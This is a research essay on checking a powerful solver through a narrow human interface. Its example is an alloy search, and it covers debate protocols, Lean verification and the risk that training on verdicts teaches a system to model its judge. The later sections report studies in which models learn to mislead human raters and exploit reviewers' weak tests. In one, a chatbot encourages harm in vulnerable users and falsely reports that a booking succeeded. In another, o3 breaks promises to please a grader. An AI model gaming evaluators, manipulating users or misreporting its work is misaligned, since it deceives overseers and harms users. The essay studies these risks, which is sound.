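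Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason for hiding things disappears if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages at no cost. They also prove, more usefully for a thin interface, that if the person knows the assistant's rule for deleting lines, the shorter list gives her information that the full list didn't, since she can infer that the missing versions won't work. An optimal assistant never has to interfere if interference is judged by its whole policy rather than by single actions. If she knows the policy, her beliefs stay well calibrated even when an assistant does interfere, although she may be less certain. An engineer can know the rule behind a printed form but is much less likely to know the rule that a large neural network follows.

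Another reason to interfere is to find out what the person wants. Suppose she cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only slightly about the brand. Both computers on offer have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the slight preference. An assistant that will have to choose for her later can learn more by making one of them look like a graphics machine. To do this, it needs to know how she chooses, but little about what she wants. Emmons and colleagues show that such interference can be the best response to a person who always picks what looks best to her at the moment. It becomes unnecessary if she and the assistant can exchange messages freely. A presenter with ten questions can ask about weight and welding directly, but if it needs to find out more than ten answers can settle, it may have a reason to show a misleading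 pair of alloys.

The third reason is that people make mistakes, and more information can lead to more of them. In the model that Emmons and colleagues use, a person chooses between two options that differ in value by Δ, and picks the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where a larger β means a more reliable person. A user must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual would give her the exact values, while a short summary would reveal only which setting is better, so that she would expect it to be worth 4. With β = 1, her average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual makes her more careful when the difference is 7, but she was already choosing well, and it makes her more careless when the difference is 1.

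The order reverses if she is less reliable. With β = 0.5, the same formula gives 3.52 for the summary and 3.71 for the manual. The assistant therefore needs an influence model to choose the right document, because it has to know both β and that her mistakes follow this formula. The formula also leaves out the manual's most obvious drawback, its length, since it makes her mistakes depend only on how far apart the options seem.

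Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one that the person can see and one that she can't. The assistant knows the second number for some products and can hide any product from her. If it has to hide a given number of products, it should hide those with the lowest second numbers, counting unknown ones as 0.5. The assistant can work this out entirely from what it knows about the products.

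How many products the assistant should hide depends on how reliably the person chooses. Suppose the assistant knows the second number for two of the five products. If she chooses at random, the average value is 1.0 when she sees all five and about 1.21 when the assistant hides four, which makes the choice for her. If she always picks the best of what she sees, the average is 1.33 when she sees all five and still 1.21 when she sees only one. In simulations of 30,000 trials per setting, hiding as many products as possible was best for a person who chose almost at random. For more reliable people, the assistant had to weigh what it could convey by hiding products against the information it would take away. When it knew none of the second numbers, hiding products only did harm. These trials used a formula to simulate the person's choices, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects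 to later work.

### Side effects on what people believe

A system can also change people's beliefs without trying to. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study changes to what people know or believe that are not part of a system's stated objective. A system may create a false belief, or leave someone ignorant of something she used to know. The alloy solver could do this by switching to a new corrosion scale between batches, so that a "B" no longer means what the engineer thinks. A true belief can do harm too. In one of the paper's examples, a man believes that a shopping mall is closed and that it would be safe if it were open. When his assistant correctly tells him it is open, he goes and catches an infection.

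Their remedy is to give the system an extra reward at the end of its task, in proportion to how well the person can be expected to do afterwards, given the actual state of the world and everything she has observed. They tested it with a simulated robot that cooks in a kitchen before a simulated person comes in. They compared this robot with one that ignored the person and one that assumed she could see everything, including the insides of closed cupboards.

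In one test, the robot had to put away dishes and cooking utensils. The robot that ignored the person put everything in the nearest cupboard, and she took seven extra steps looking for the dishes. When she needed the utensils instead, she took one extra step with the robot that assumed she could see everything, because it had put them where they would have been closest for someone who knew they were there. The robot with the new reward took four extra steps itself to put each item back where she expected it. In two further tests, only this robot avoided knocking over a wet-floor sign, without which she would have slipped, and closed a cupboard of expired food, which she would otherwise have found and eaten.

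These are the clearest results here in favour of modelling what a person knows, since a model of her goals that ignored the limits of her knowledge failed in three of the five tests. But Klassen and colleagues wrote the model of the person by hand, and they say that obtaining one in practice is an important challenge. A much simpler robot would also have avoided all the harms by leaving everything as it had found it. The presenter can follow a similar rule for some of its side effects, for instance by never changing a scale without printing a notice. It can't follow the rule for the page as a whole, because the page is meant to change what the engineer believes.

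### Presenters that don't adapt

The builders may decide not to give the presenter any information about the engineer. They could use the metallurgist's form, fill the page with a random sample of the solver's findings, or give the engineer the full record to search.

The form in effect fixes K, based on what the metallurgist thought engineers knew. It suits readers like the ones he had in mind but wastes space for a corrosion specialist. Its great advantage is that the engineer can learn its rule. If the form always has a row for cracks, an empty row means the solver found none, whereas an adaptive presenter might have left cracks out because it predicted she wouldn't ask. But the form can't show her any discovery that doesn't fit one of its rows.

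A random sample can include discoveries that nobody foresaw, and it gives any reader a fair picture of how common each kind of result is. The negative result on teaching suggests that a presenter with no knowledge of its reader may not be able to do much better. But a random sample often misses rare facts. If 1% of the alloys have some unexpected fault and the page has room for 20, the chance that at least one faulty alloy appears is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A 95% chance would require 299 alloys, and the engineer would still have to recognise the fault among hundreds of ordinary results.

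If the engineer searches the full record herself, she supplies the model of the reader, because she knows what she has already read and what worries her. She can follow up a surprise at once. But she won't search for salt air if she never thinks of it. She will also need a search tool to rank the results, because the record covers millions of alloys. The tool could always sort by density, which would make it another fixed form, or it could learn which results she tends to open, which would mean building a model of her.

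The builders could combine all three by giving most of the page to the form and a few lines to random findings, and making the record available on request. She would still miss a rare discovery if it had no row on the form and she didn't think to look for it. The presenter could catch some of these by comparing the solver's results with metallurgy textbooks and printing those that differ most, which takes no information about her in particular. But if the textbooks already covered the price and scarcity of hafnium, the presenter would leave them out, and she would go on believing that hafnium is easy to buy. To correct a mistake that only she makes, the presenter has to find out about it or print the fact for everyone in case somebody has it wrong.

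## Can a few human answers check long work without the system predicting the human?

The engineer needs a well-chosen page because she can't read the solver's work. She could manage with much less if a machine checked the work and she only had to read its conclusion. Mathematicians can already do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones and a few axioms. It can accept or reject a million-step proof that nobody has read, and it needs no information about people.

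Machine-checked proof is the strongest case for a thin interface because logical dependence determines what the engineer has to read, regardless of what she knows or wants. She still has to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions of the terms in it, and the definitions of the terms in those definitions. A computer can compile this list by tracing each term back to its source.

Suppose the solver can prove that its simulated alloy stretches by less than 1% in 10,000 hours in dry air, at any temperature up to 1,000°C. If the proof relies on the air being dry, the kernel will reject it unless the statement or a definition includes that condition. So the presenter can't leave the condition out, whether by mistake or because it predicts that the engineer won't ask about salt air. The engineer might still miss the condition if it is inside a definition of "normal operation". A theorem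 about the simulated alloy also can't prove that the real alloy behaves the same way.

### Trusting the definitions

The Liquid Tensor Experiment tried this arrangement on a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Scholze wasn't entirely sure of the proof, and in December 2020 he publicly backed an attempt to check it in Lean. According to the project's description, *lean liquid*, Johan Commelin and his team announced the first half of the verification in May 2021 and completed the second in July 2022.

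The final statement, that certain mathematical objects written Ext are all zero, takes only a few lines of code. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* points out that the team could have made this true by defining Ext as zero, or through an innocent mistake with the same effect. In either case, the kernel would have accepted the proof even though the theorem was meaningless.

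The team therefore added a folder of examples, each with a machine-checked proof, to show that the definitions behave as they should. For the real numbers, they proved that Lean's version is an ordered number system without gaps, and that any other such system matches it in exactly one way. A reader who accepts this description of the real numbers doesn't have to read how Lean constructs them. The idea arose in a chat thread, *examples* (Commelin, 2022), where Commelin said the aim was to give evidence "that we actually verified what we claimed we did".

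A computer can list the definitions that need checking, but people had to choose the examples. Commelin wanted to prove that each object equals what a reader would expect it to be, and the team tried to write for mathematicians with little experience of Lean. They had a knowledge model of their readers, much as the metallurgist had one when he designed his form. The choice of examples matters because a true example can be useless. If the team had defined Ext as zero, every example in which Ext is zero would still hold, but a single example in which Ext is nonzero would rule out that mistake. A presenter that wanted to hide a bad definition could print only useless examples.

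### What the kernel certified for OpenAI

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable and worried mainly about those without a Lean proof.

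Lean didn't help anyone decide what to read. OpenAI had to publish a guide of about 40 pages, and one mathematician found even the list of summaries overwhelming. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Likewise, if a solver could prove a thousand theorems about alloys, the presenter would still have to choose which ones to put on the page.

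A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It published a 166-page paper together with a Lean proof. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was correct but could learn very little from it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team, then compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the code isn't a faithful translation and often imposes stronger conditions on the functions involved. The kernel's acceptance of the code therefore doesn't show that the paper's argument is right.

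Hansen nevertheless thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Outsiders can trust the result without trusting the paper because OpenAI didn't write the formal statement. People had already formalized and vetted the statement, which came with only technical changes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean.

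The alloy company could copy this arrangement by having the metallurgist write the formal requirement before the solver starts. The solver then couldn't influence what the engineer reads. But if the presenter adds an explanation in plain English, the kernel won't have checked it, and it may describe a different argument from the one the kernel accepted.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that failed to express the intended problem. At least 83% of these errors arose in translating text that was accurate and explicit. In other cases the original text left out something mathematicians take for granted, or was itself mistaken. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven were still valid problems and no easier than the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three made a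 weaker claim than the original. The last three are dangerous because the kernel may approve a proof that doesn't establish what people wanted to know.

A solver that tries every statement will find the easy ones first, so three weakened statements in a hundred can make up a much larger share of its proofs. If it could prove all three and one in ten of the other 97, nearly a quarter of its proofs would be of weakened statements. This would happen even if the solver had no information about people. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run provers on the whole collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements.

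This also gives them a way to find errors. If a prover disproves an easy case that everyone knows is true, one of the definitions must be wrong. More than a third of the collection is simple supporting statements, many written as tests of this kind. The alloy builders could do the same by asking the solver to prove that an ordinary steel bar counts as "weldable". If it proves the opposite, the metallurgist has defined the word badly, and he can discover this without a model of the engineer.

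No test of this sort can show that a statement matches what somebody had in mind. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) treats faithfulness as a separate requirement from getting Lean to accept a statement, and notes that one informal claim may have several faithful translations, so a computer can't just check each attempt against a reference translation. *Formal Conjectures* uses language models to compare the formal and informal versions, but those models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so in a domain-restricted system a person has to make the comparison. This is a good use of her few answers, because she has to judge a page of statements and definitions instead of a million steps.

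### One bad step in a thousand

Most of the decisions behind a recommended alloy don't have formal definitions. Somebody has to judge whether a supplier is reliable enough, whether an old experiment was sound, or whether a small crack matters. Suppose the solver's argument has 1,000 steps of this kind, and the engineer would reject exactly one if she saw it. If the presenter picks ten steps at random and asks her about each, it has a 1% chance of finding the bad one. For a 95% chance, it would have to ask about 950 steps.

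Random checks do much better when bad steps are common, as they are with a careless solver. If the engineer would reject 30% of the steps, ten random checks have a 97% chance of including at least one bad step. Random checks work badly when the solver is careful everywhere except in a single place.

Mathematics has a way to catch a single bad step, but it requires exact definitions. By the PCP theorem, a prover can rewrite certain proofs so that a checker can test them by reading only three randomly chosen bits. The rewriting spreads the effect of any error through the whole text. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem fails once the work relies on a black box, which gives answers but whose workings nobody can write down. The engineer's judgement is a black box in this sense.

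An opponent can replace the rewriting. If a second system reads all 1,000 steps and points to the bad one, the engineer has to answer only one question. But the opponent has to know which step she would reject. Suppose it guesses her verdict on each step with 90% accuracy, and the presenter asks her about ten steps chosen at random from those the opponent suspects. The opponent will also suspect about a hundred good steps, so the chance of asking about the bad one is only 9%. With 99% accuracy, the chance is about 87%. The saving in questions therefore depends almost entirely on how well the opponent predicts her verdicts.

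### Debate with a single human answer

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *AI safety via debate* as a way to check long work with a few human answers. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which has won. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. In the original theory, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win, which no real system could carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols, called *doubly-efficient debate*, in which both the honest debater and the judge need far fewer steps.

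In their model, a task is a list of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, some of which call for human judgement. Debater A claims that the answer is yes, and debater B disputes it. In the simplest protocol,

1. A writes out all T steps and their results.
2. B names one step that it claims is wrong, and the earlier results on which that step depends.
3. The verifier looks only at this step, asks a person about it if it needs judgement, and decides the debate.

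If A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by carrying out the instructions itself. If A has done everything correctly, B has no error to point to. The verifier needs human judgements on, in effect, only one disputed step, so the number of judgements stays constant however large T is. This version lets the verifier read selected parts of A's record and the participants question separate copies of the debaters that can't coordinate their answers.

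Another version needs no such questioning. A reports the state of the work at the halfway point, and B claims that A has lied about either the first half or the second. They then split the half B picked in the same way. With 1,000 steps, ten splits narrow the dispute to a single step. B picks the half each time, and the engineer judges only the step that remains.

Both debaters have to carry out the instructions, including every step that calls for her judgement. In the mathematics, they can consult an *oracle*, which gives them the human answer to any question without using human time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, in practice, a person answers when the verifier consults the oracle, while a debater uses what it has learned to predict what a person would answer. They call this distinction critical because it is why only the verifier's questions count towards the number of human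 judgements needed.

So the saving depends on predicting the human. If all 1,000 steps needed the engineer's judgement and the debaters had to ask her instead of predicting her answers, A would need 1,000 answers to write its record and B might need as many again to check it. Judging the debate with a single question at the end would then save no work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this dependence among the limits of their theory, which they say assumes systems able to "very accurately simulate human judgements on any query". They leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

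In the proposal for using the trained system, the debate still runs whenever the system gets a task, but no person takes part. Users trust A's output as long as B doesn't object. The interface then contains no human answers, because the models' predictions of what people would say have replaced them.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for work that consults an oracle. The difficulty remains without an opponent, because the prover would still need the human answers to do the work.

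### When the judge isn't consistent or isn't right

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each human answer as random. A must now state the probability of a yes at every step. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to combine all the good studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A excludes a study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. If B disputes this, the verifier puts the question to human raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The debaters therefore argue about how people would judge the study, not about whether it is flawed.

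The number of people required can be enormous. It depends on a constant K, which limits how far small changes in the answers can affect the result. If every probability shifts by at most 0.001, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × 0.001. The written protocol settles a dispute with

r = 192 × (150K)² × ln 100

human answers, which for K = 1 is about 20 million. This number doesn't grow with the length of the work, so it is a saving for a task with a trillion steps. For 1,000 steps it would be far cheaper to ask about everything. (The researchers also proved this theorem in Lean, with different constants, and advise readers who are unsure to trust those.) The protocol also treats repeated answers as independent, whereas an engineer who has just answered a question will probably repeat herself.

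A more serious difficulty is that the theorems treat the human answers as the standard of correctness. If the engineer approves a step that will fail in salt air, the theory counts the step as right, and B has no reason to object to it. A dishonest B can also exploit her errors in the other direction. Suppose she wrongly rejects one good step in 200, and her errors are independent. If the presenter picks one step of a flawless argument at random, she will pass it 99.5% of the time. But with 1,000 steps, there is a 99.3% chance that she would wrongly reject at least one, and an opponent who knows exactly where she errs can always find it. Knowledge of the judge therefore makes an honest opponent more efficient, but it also helps a dishonest one defeat a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when the judge is wrong about some questions.

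### Flaws that the opponent can't find

Sometimes an opponent that understands the judge perfectly still can't point to the bad step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, deals with *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater splits a problem so that one part is wrong but neither debater can feasibly work out which. The paper's example is whether a large number is prime. The dishonest debater, A, could divide the possible factors into a hundred ranges and claim that none contains a factor. A fast test may show the opponent, B, that the number isn't prime, so at least one claim must be false. To say which, B would have to find a factor, and for large numbers this can take far too long.

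In the new protocol, B gives probabilities instead of identifying a false claim. Suppose that exactly one of the hundred claims is false and B can't tell them apart. B can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and still conclude that the argument fails, because it expects one false claim among the hundred. If there are q parts and A obfuscates again in the next round, B's probability will be off by at most 1/q². With q = 100, these errors add up to at most 1% over all the parts. The proof relies on *computational indistinguishability*, meaning that no feasible calculation can tell two things apart.

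This addresses the opponent's lack of computing power, but the opponent still has to know just as much about people, at least where the parts are questions of judgement. Estimating the probability that the engineer would accept a supplier means predicting the engineer, whereas the probability that a range of numbers contains a factor is a matter of arithmetic.

### Which steps require a prediction

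Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow the oracle in doubly-efficient debate to include search results and sensor readings, so a foundry could serve as the oracle instead of a person. If A claims that a bar of the alloy will survive a salt bath and B disputes it, the company can cast a bar and test it. B has to predict how the metal will behave when it chooses which claim to dispute, but it doesn't need a model of the engineer, as long as the test gives a reading that nobody has to interpret.

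Suppose the case for an alloy has 1,000 steps, of which 940 are calculations, 50 are claims about real metal, and 10 are judgements about what the company should accept. The kernel can check the calculations, and an opponent that knows only metallurgy can pick out the physical claims that most need a test. The engineer can make all ten judgements herself, so neither debater has to predict them.

If there are 100 judgements instead of ten, and she would reject one of them, ten random questions will find it 10% of the time. To do better, the presenter needs a way to tell which judgements she might reject. This could be an opponent that predicts her, or a rule from the metallurgist, such as "ask about anything that adds more than 2% to the weight". Like his form, the rule would leave the prediction to him rather than the machine, but it would miss anything he didn't foresee.

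The count of ten also depends on the judgements being easy to recognise. The limit of 1% stretch in the solver's theorem looks like part of a calculation, but somebody had to decide that 1% was acceptable. The kernel will check that the alloy stays below the limit, but it won't check whether the limit is acceptable. The engineer can question the limit only if she reads the theorem's statement closely enough to notice that somebody chose it.

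## Does training on the judge's verdicts build a model of the judge anyway?

A solver doesn't need information about the engineer to search for alloys, since a metal behaves the same way whoever approves it. But training strengthens whatever raises the solver's score, whether or not the task requires it. If the builders score the solver by the engineer's verdicts, information about her raises the score, so the solver may acquire it anyway.

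In the salt-air example, 10% of the solver's candidates were good, and the engineer passed 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad, so 14% of candidates got a yes. If the solver improves until 20% of its candidates are good, 23% get a yes. If it gets no better at metallurgy but its bad candidates are mostly ones that fail in salt air, 81.5% get a yes. With one point for each yes, exploiting the engineer's blind spot adds 67.5 points per hundred candidates, while doubling the number of good alloys adds nine.

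The solver can collect these points without thinking about the judge. Training could just make it favor certain mixtures of metals. This preference would still be an error profile, because it contains information about which bad alloys she passes. But an inspector who searched the solver for reasoning about people would find none.

### Optimizing the user

Telling an AI to maximize a quantity that depends on the user's responses also tells it to optimize the user. Arbital's *User maximization* gives the example of an AI that picks the policy that makes it most likely to carry out the user's instructions. If those instructions are a variable in the formula, the AI can raise its score by getting the user to give easier ones.

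Suppose the engineer sets a target for the alloy search, and the builders reward the system if the solver meets it. The chance of success under a policy p is

P(success | p) = Σ P(t | p) P(met | t),

where t is the target she sets. Let the solver have a 30% chance of making the blade 10% lighter and a 90% chance of making it 5% lighter. After a neutral page, she chooses the harder target 80% of the time, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 42%. After a page that dwells on how often light alloys crack, she chooses the easier target 80% of the time, and the chance rises to 78%. The solver is no better than before. The term P(t | p), which says how each page affects her choice, is an influence model.

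If the metallurgist fixes the target at 10% in advance, the chance of success is 30% whatever is on the page, and the system gains nothing by influencing her. Builders can protect some instructions this way, but a thin interface exists because the metallurgist couldn't settle everything beforehand. The engineer answers the ten questions after the page is written, so the page can affect the answers.

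Yudkowsky writes in *User manipulation* that an AI has this kind of incentive by default whenever getting something it wants involves interacting with its users or programmers. Even with that incentive, a system that knew nothing about the engineer couldn't predict which page would lower her target. But if it were trained on her responses, it could still find out by trial and error.

### Learning to say what the judge would say

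Christiano considered hiding information about people from a system trained to answer questions, so that it wouldn't learn to say what a person would say instead. A system that already has a model of people for some other purpose could reuse that model to produce its answers, and hiding all information about people would prevent this.

He also saw a route that hiding can't close, because the training questions themselves reveal how people see the world. His *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) explains how this could happen. Suppose the solver represents a blade as positions of atoms, whereas the engineer thinks in terms of cracks and rust. To answer her questions honestly, the solver needs a translation c from each state s′ in its own model to a state in hers. But it could also answer by predicting the photograph that her microscope would take, and then working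 out what she would conclude from it. This indirect translation is

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)),

where O′(s′) is the photograph the solver predicts, O(s) is the photograph the engineer would expect from state s, and P is her beliefs about the blade. The two translations agree as long as photographs show what matters. If a crack lies below the surface, c gives "cracked" and c* gives "sound".

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar case, in which someone has stolen a diamond and hacked the camera to make the diamond appear safe. A system that simulates its human judge gives the same answers as it would if the diamond were still there, because the camera shows the same picture.

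Training might favour c* if it is simpler to learn than c. Christiano thought this plausible, because people may arrive at their view of the world by looking for simple models that predict well, and there is no similar reason for c to be simple. He wasn't confident in the comparison and didn't think that human minds work like the ones in his example. The danger he describes doesn't depend on the system having another reason to predict people, because each time the engineer labels a blade as cracked or sound, the solver gets evidence about what she means by those words and what she infers from a photograph.

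Her mistakes create a more direct incentive to predict her. At the rates above, she gives the wrong verdict on 50 of every 1,000 alloys. A system that predicts her can match those 50 verdicts, while an honest one will disagree with them. *A problem and three ideas* points out that predicting the person will do better than answering honestly wherever the labels are wrong. It also supposes that both methods must first work out what happened, so they share almost all their computation and differ only in how they extract an answer. An inspector would then have to find the difference in a small part of the system. The builders could train only on comparisons so clear that nobody would get them wrong, but they would have to know to leave out those involving salt air.

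Christiano worried about relying on secrecy, but he conceded that hiding information about people defeats the particular arguments he had given for why the problem is hard. He would have looked there for further loopholes if every other approach had failed.

### How much can verdicts teach?

There is a limit to what a system can learn about the engineer from her verdicts alone. A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and less if one answer is more common. If she approves 90% of what she sees, a verdict carries on average at most

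−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so 10,000 verdicts carry at most about 4,700 bits. That is the yield of a thousand pages with ten questions each, and it would fit into about 590 characters of plain text. Part of it concerns the alloys. If she is right 95% of the time about good and bad alloys alike, a system that already knew the quality of each one could learn at most 2,900 bits about her.

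This is very little information for a system that has learned nothing about people. It would have to work out from a string of yeses and noes that somebody is answering, that she has beliefs, and that some of them are false. A system pretrained on human text has already learned all of this and only needs to find out what sort of person the judge is. Picking one description out of a million takes about 20 bits, which 43 verdicts could supply if all the information in them were about the judge.

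But a solver needs far less information to learn the judge's error profile than to model her mind. If 400 of the verdicts concern alloys that fail in salt air, and she passes 80% of them, the solver can estimate that share with a standard error of two percentage points. With 10,000 verdicts, it could do the same for 25 kinds of fault. It needs no concept of a person, only the kinds of fault, which it knows from metallurgy. A solver ignorant of people is therefore unlikely to acquire a knowledge model or a value model of the judge, but it can still learn the error profile that defeats the audit.

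The limit also applies only to what the system learns from the verdicts. Builders often train a second program, called a *reward model*, to predict people's verdicts, and then let the system practise against it as often as they like. If they build the reward model from a language model, its scores also reflect what that model learned from human text. The system could learn things about people from a million such scores that it could never learn from 10,000 verdicts. But without a reward model, as Shah argued, the system can't learn much about what the judge wants either, because the verdicts carry so few bits.

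### Judging the work or only its result

The engineer reveals more about herself if she judges each step of the solver's work instead of only the result. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps and she approves 90% of what she sees. One verdict on the result carries less than half a bit of information, while verdicts on all the steps carry up to 470 bits in total.

Shah conceded to Garrabrant that feedback on a system's reasoning gives it more information about people than feedback on its results. He argued that results can be fairly independent of people, since a metal bar breaks at a certain load whoever pulls it. But nobody has a correct method for judging reasoning that is independent of human habits, so a system that receives such judgments will pick up some of those habits. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he said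 he had made up the number. For a sales system he put the increase at 1%, because such a system has to learn about people anyway. He still thought it would be very hard to train good general reasoning without this feedback.

A checkpoint where the engineer only approves finished alloys is therefore safer in this respect than one where she comments on the solver's methods. Having a testing machine give the verdict is safer still, because the breaking load contains no information about her. But the builders then lose the chance to correct a solver that reaches good results by reasoning nobody can follow.

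### When designers do the selecting

Verdicts can shape a system even if its designers never train on them, because designers who debug and retry end up favouring versions whose output passes their checks. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation".

Suppose the designers can draw on many versions of the solver, none of which has any information about the engineer. In 90% of them, she would pass 14% of the candidates, as before. In the other 10%, a quirk of the simulator makes most bad candidates the kind that fail in salt air, and she would pass 81.5%. The designers pick a version at random, show her one candidate, and try another version if she says no. The probability that the version they keep has the quirk is

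(0.1 × 0.815) / (0.1 × 0.815 + 0.9 × 0.14) ≈ 0.39.

If they keep a version only when she passes two of its candidates, the probability is 0.79.

Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this pressure partly because it operates less often than the pressure inside a system that optimizes with a human model. Designers may go through twenty versions of a system, while training may adjust it millions of times. In the example, two verdicts do a lot of harm because a tenth of the versions already have the quirk. If only one in a million had it, the designers would almost certainly never see it, but training might still produce it step by step.

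### Experiments with approval as the reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for approval improves its work or only its ability to get approved. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual way of training a model against a reward that imitates people's judgments. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

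Training raised approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for the answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs, but correctness barely improved. People also approved wrong output more often after training. Their approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, and their approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was correct, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

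The programming model never received a person's verdict during training. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues had noticed that reviewers usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, even though it had never seen them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the program the model wrote before training. The reward had built in a weakness in how reviewers check programs, and the model learned to exploit it. In the same way, a metallurgist who writes an automatic score that imitates engineers can pass on the engineers' blind spots to a solver that never receives an engineer's verdict.

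Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what the experiment shows. They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer, and that the reward models were never given the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers. They then switched to a newer model, supplied the full stories and made some smaller changes, and correctness rose from 49% to 72%.

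Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests on people. They also found that with the newer model, correctness no longer fell as reward rose, even when they cut the stories again, so the shortened stories can't be the whole explanation. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute the size of the effect Wen and colleagues report. Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

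A judge who can't see the story resembles an engineer at a thin interface, whether or not this setup is a good model of ordinary training. The engineer judges an alloy from one page, without the millions of simulations behind it. If the page lets her tell good alloys from bad ones, a solver can gain her approval by finding good alloys. Otherwise, her verdicts reward whatever sounds convincing. The rerun suggests that builders who train on verdicts should worry most about cases where the page leaves out the evidence.

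Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who judged it differently. In one setting, users asked for something like therapy, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging drug use or violence. Background details implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from those details and give them this encouragement, while treating the others properly. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of meeting none of these users.

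In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the weather at the destination was too bad to go. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation instead. Language models played all the users, so the results show what this kind of training can produce if people give such ratings, but not how often people give them.

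### Models that represent their graders

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) later tested more directly whether training makes a model act on its beliefs about whoever scores it. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

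With the early version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, while the other copy did so 24% of the time. With the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. Further reinforcement learning therefore widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a test of coding style, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 points towards the grader's supposed preference, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

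The copies learned the grader's preferences from the documents, not from its scores. Reinforcement learning had made the late version much more likely to act on beliefs about those preferences. This matters for the 4,700-bit limit because a general habit of pleasing the judge may take few bits to learn. A system pretrained on human text can then fill in the details about the judge from what it has read.

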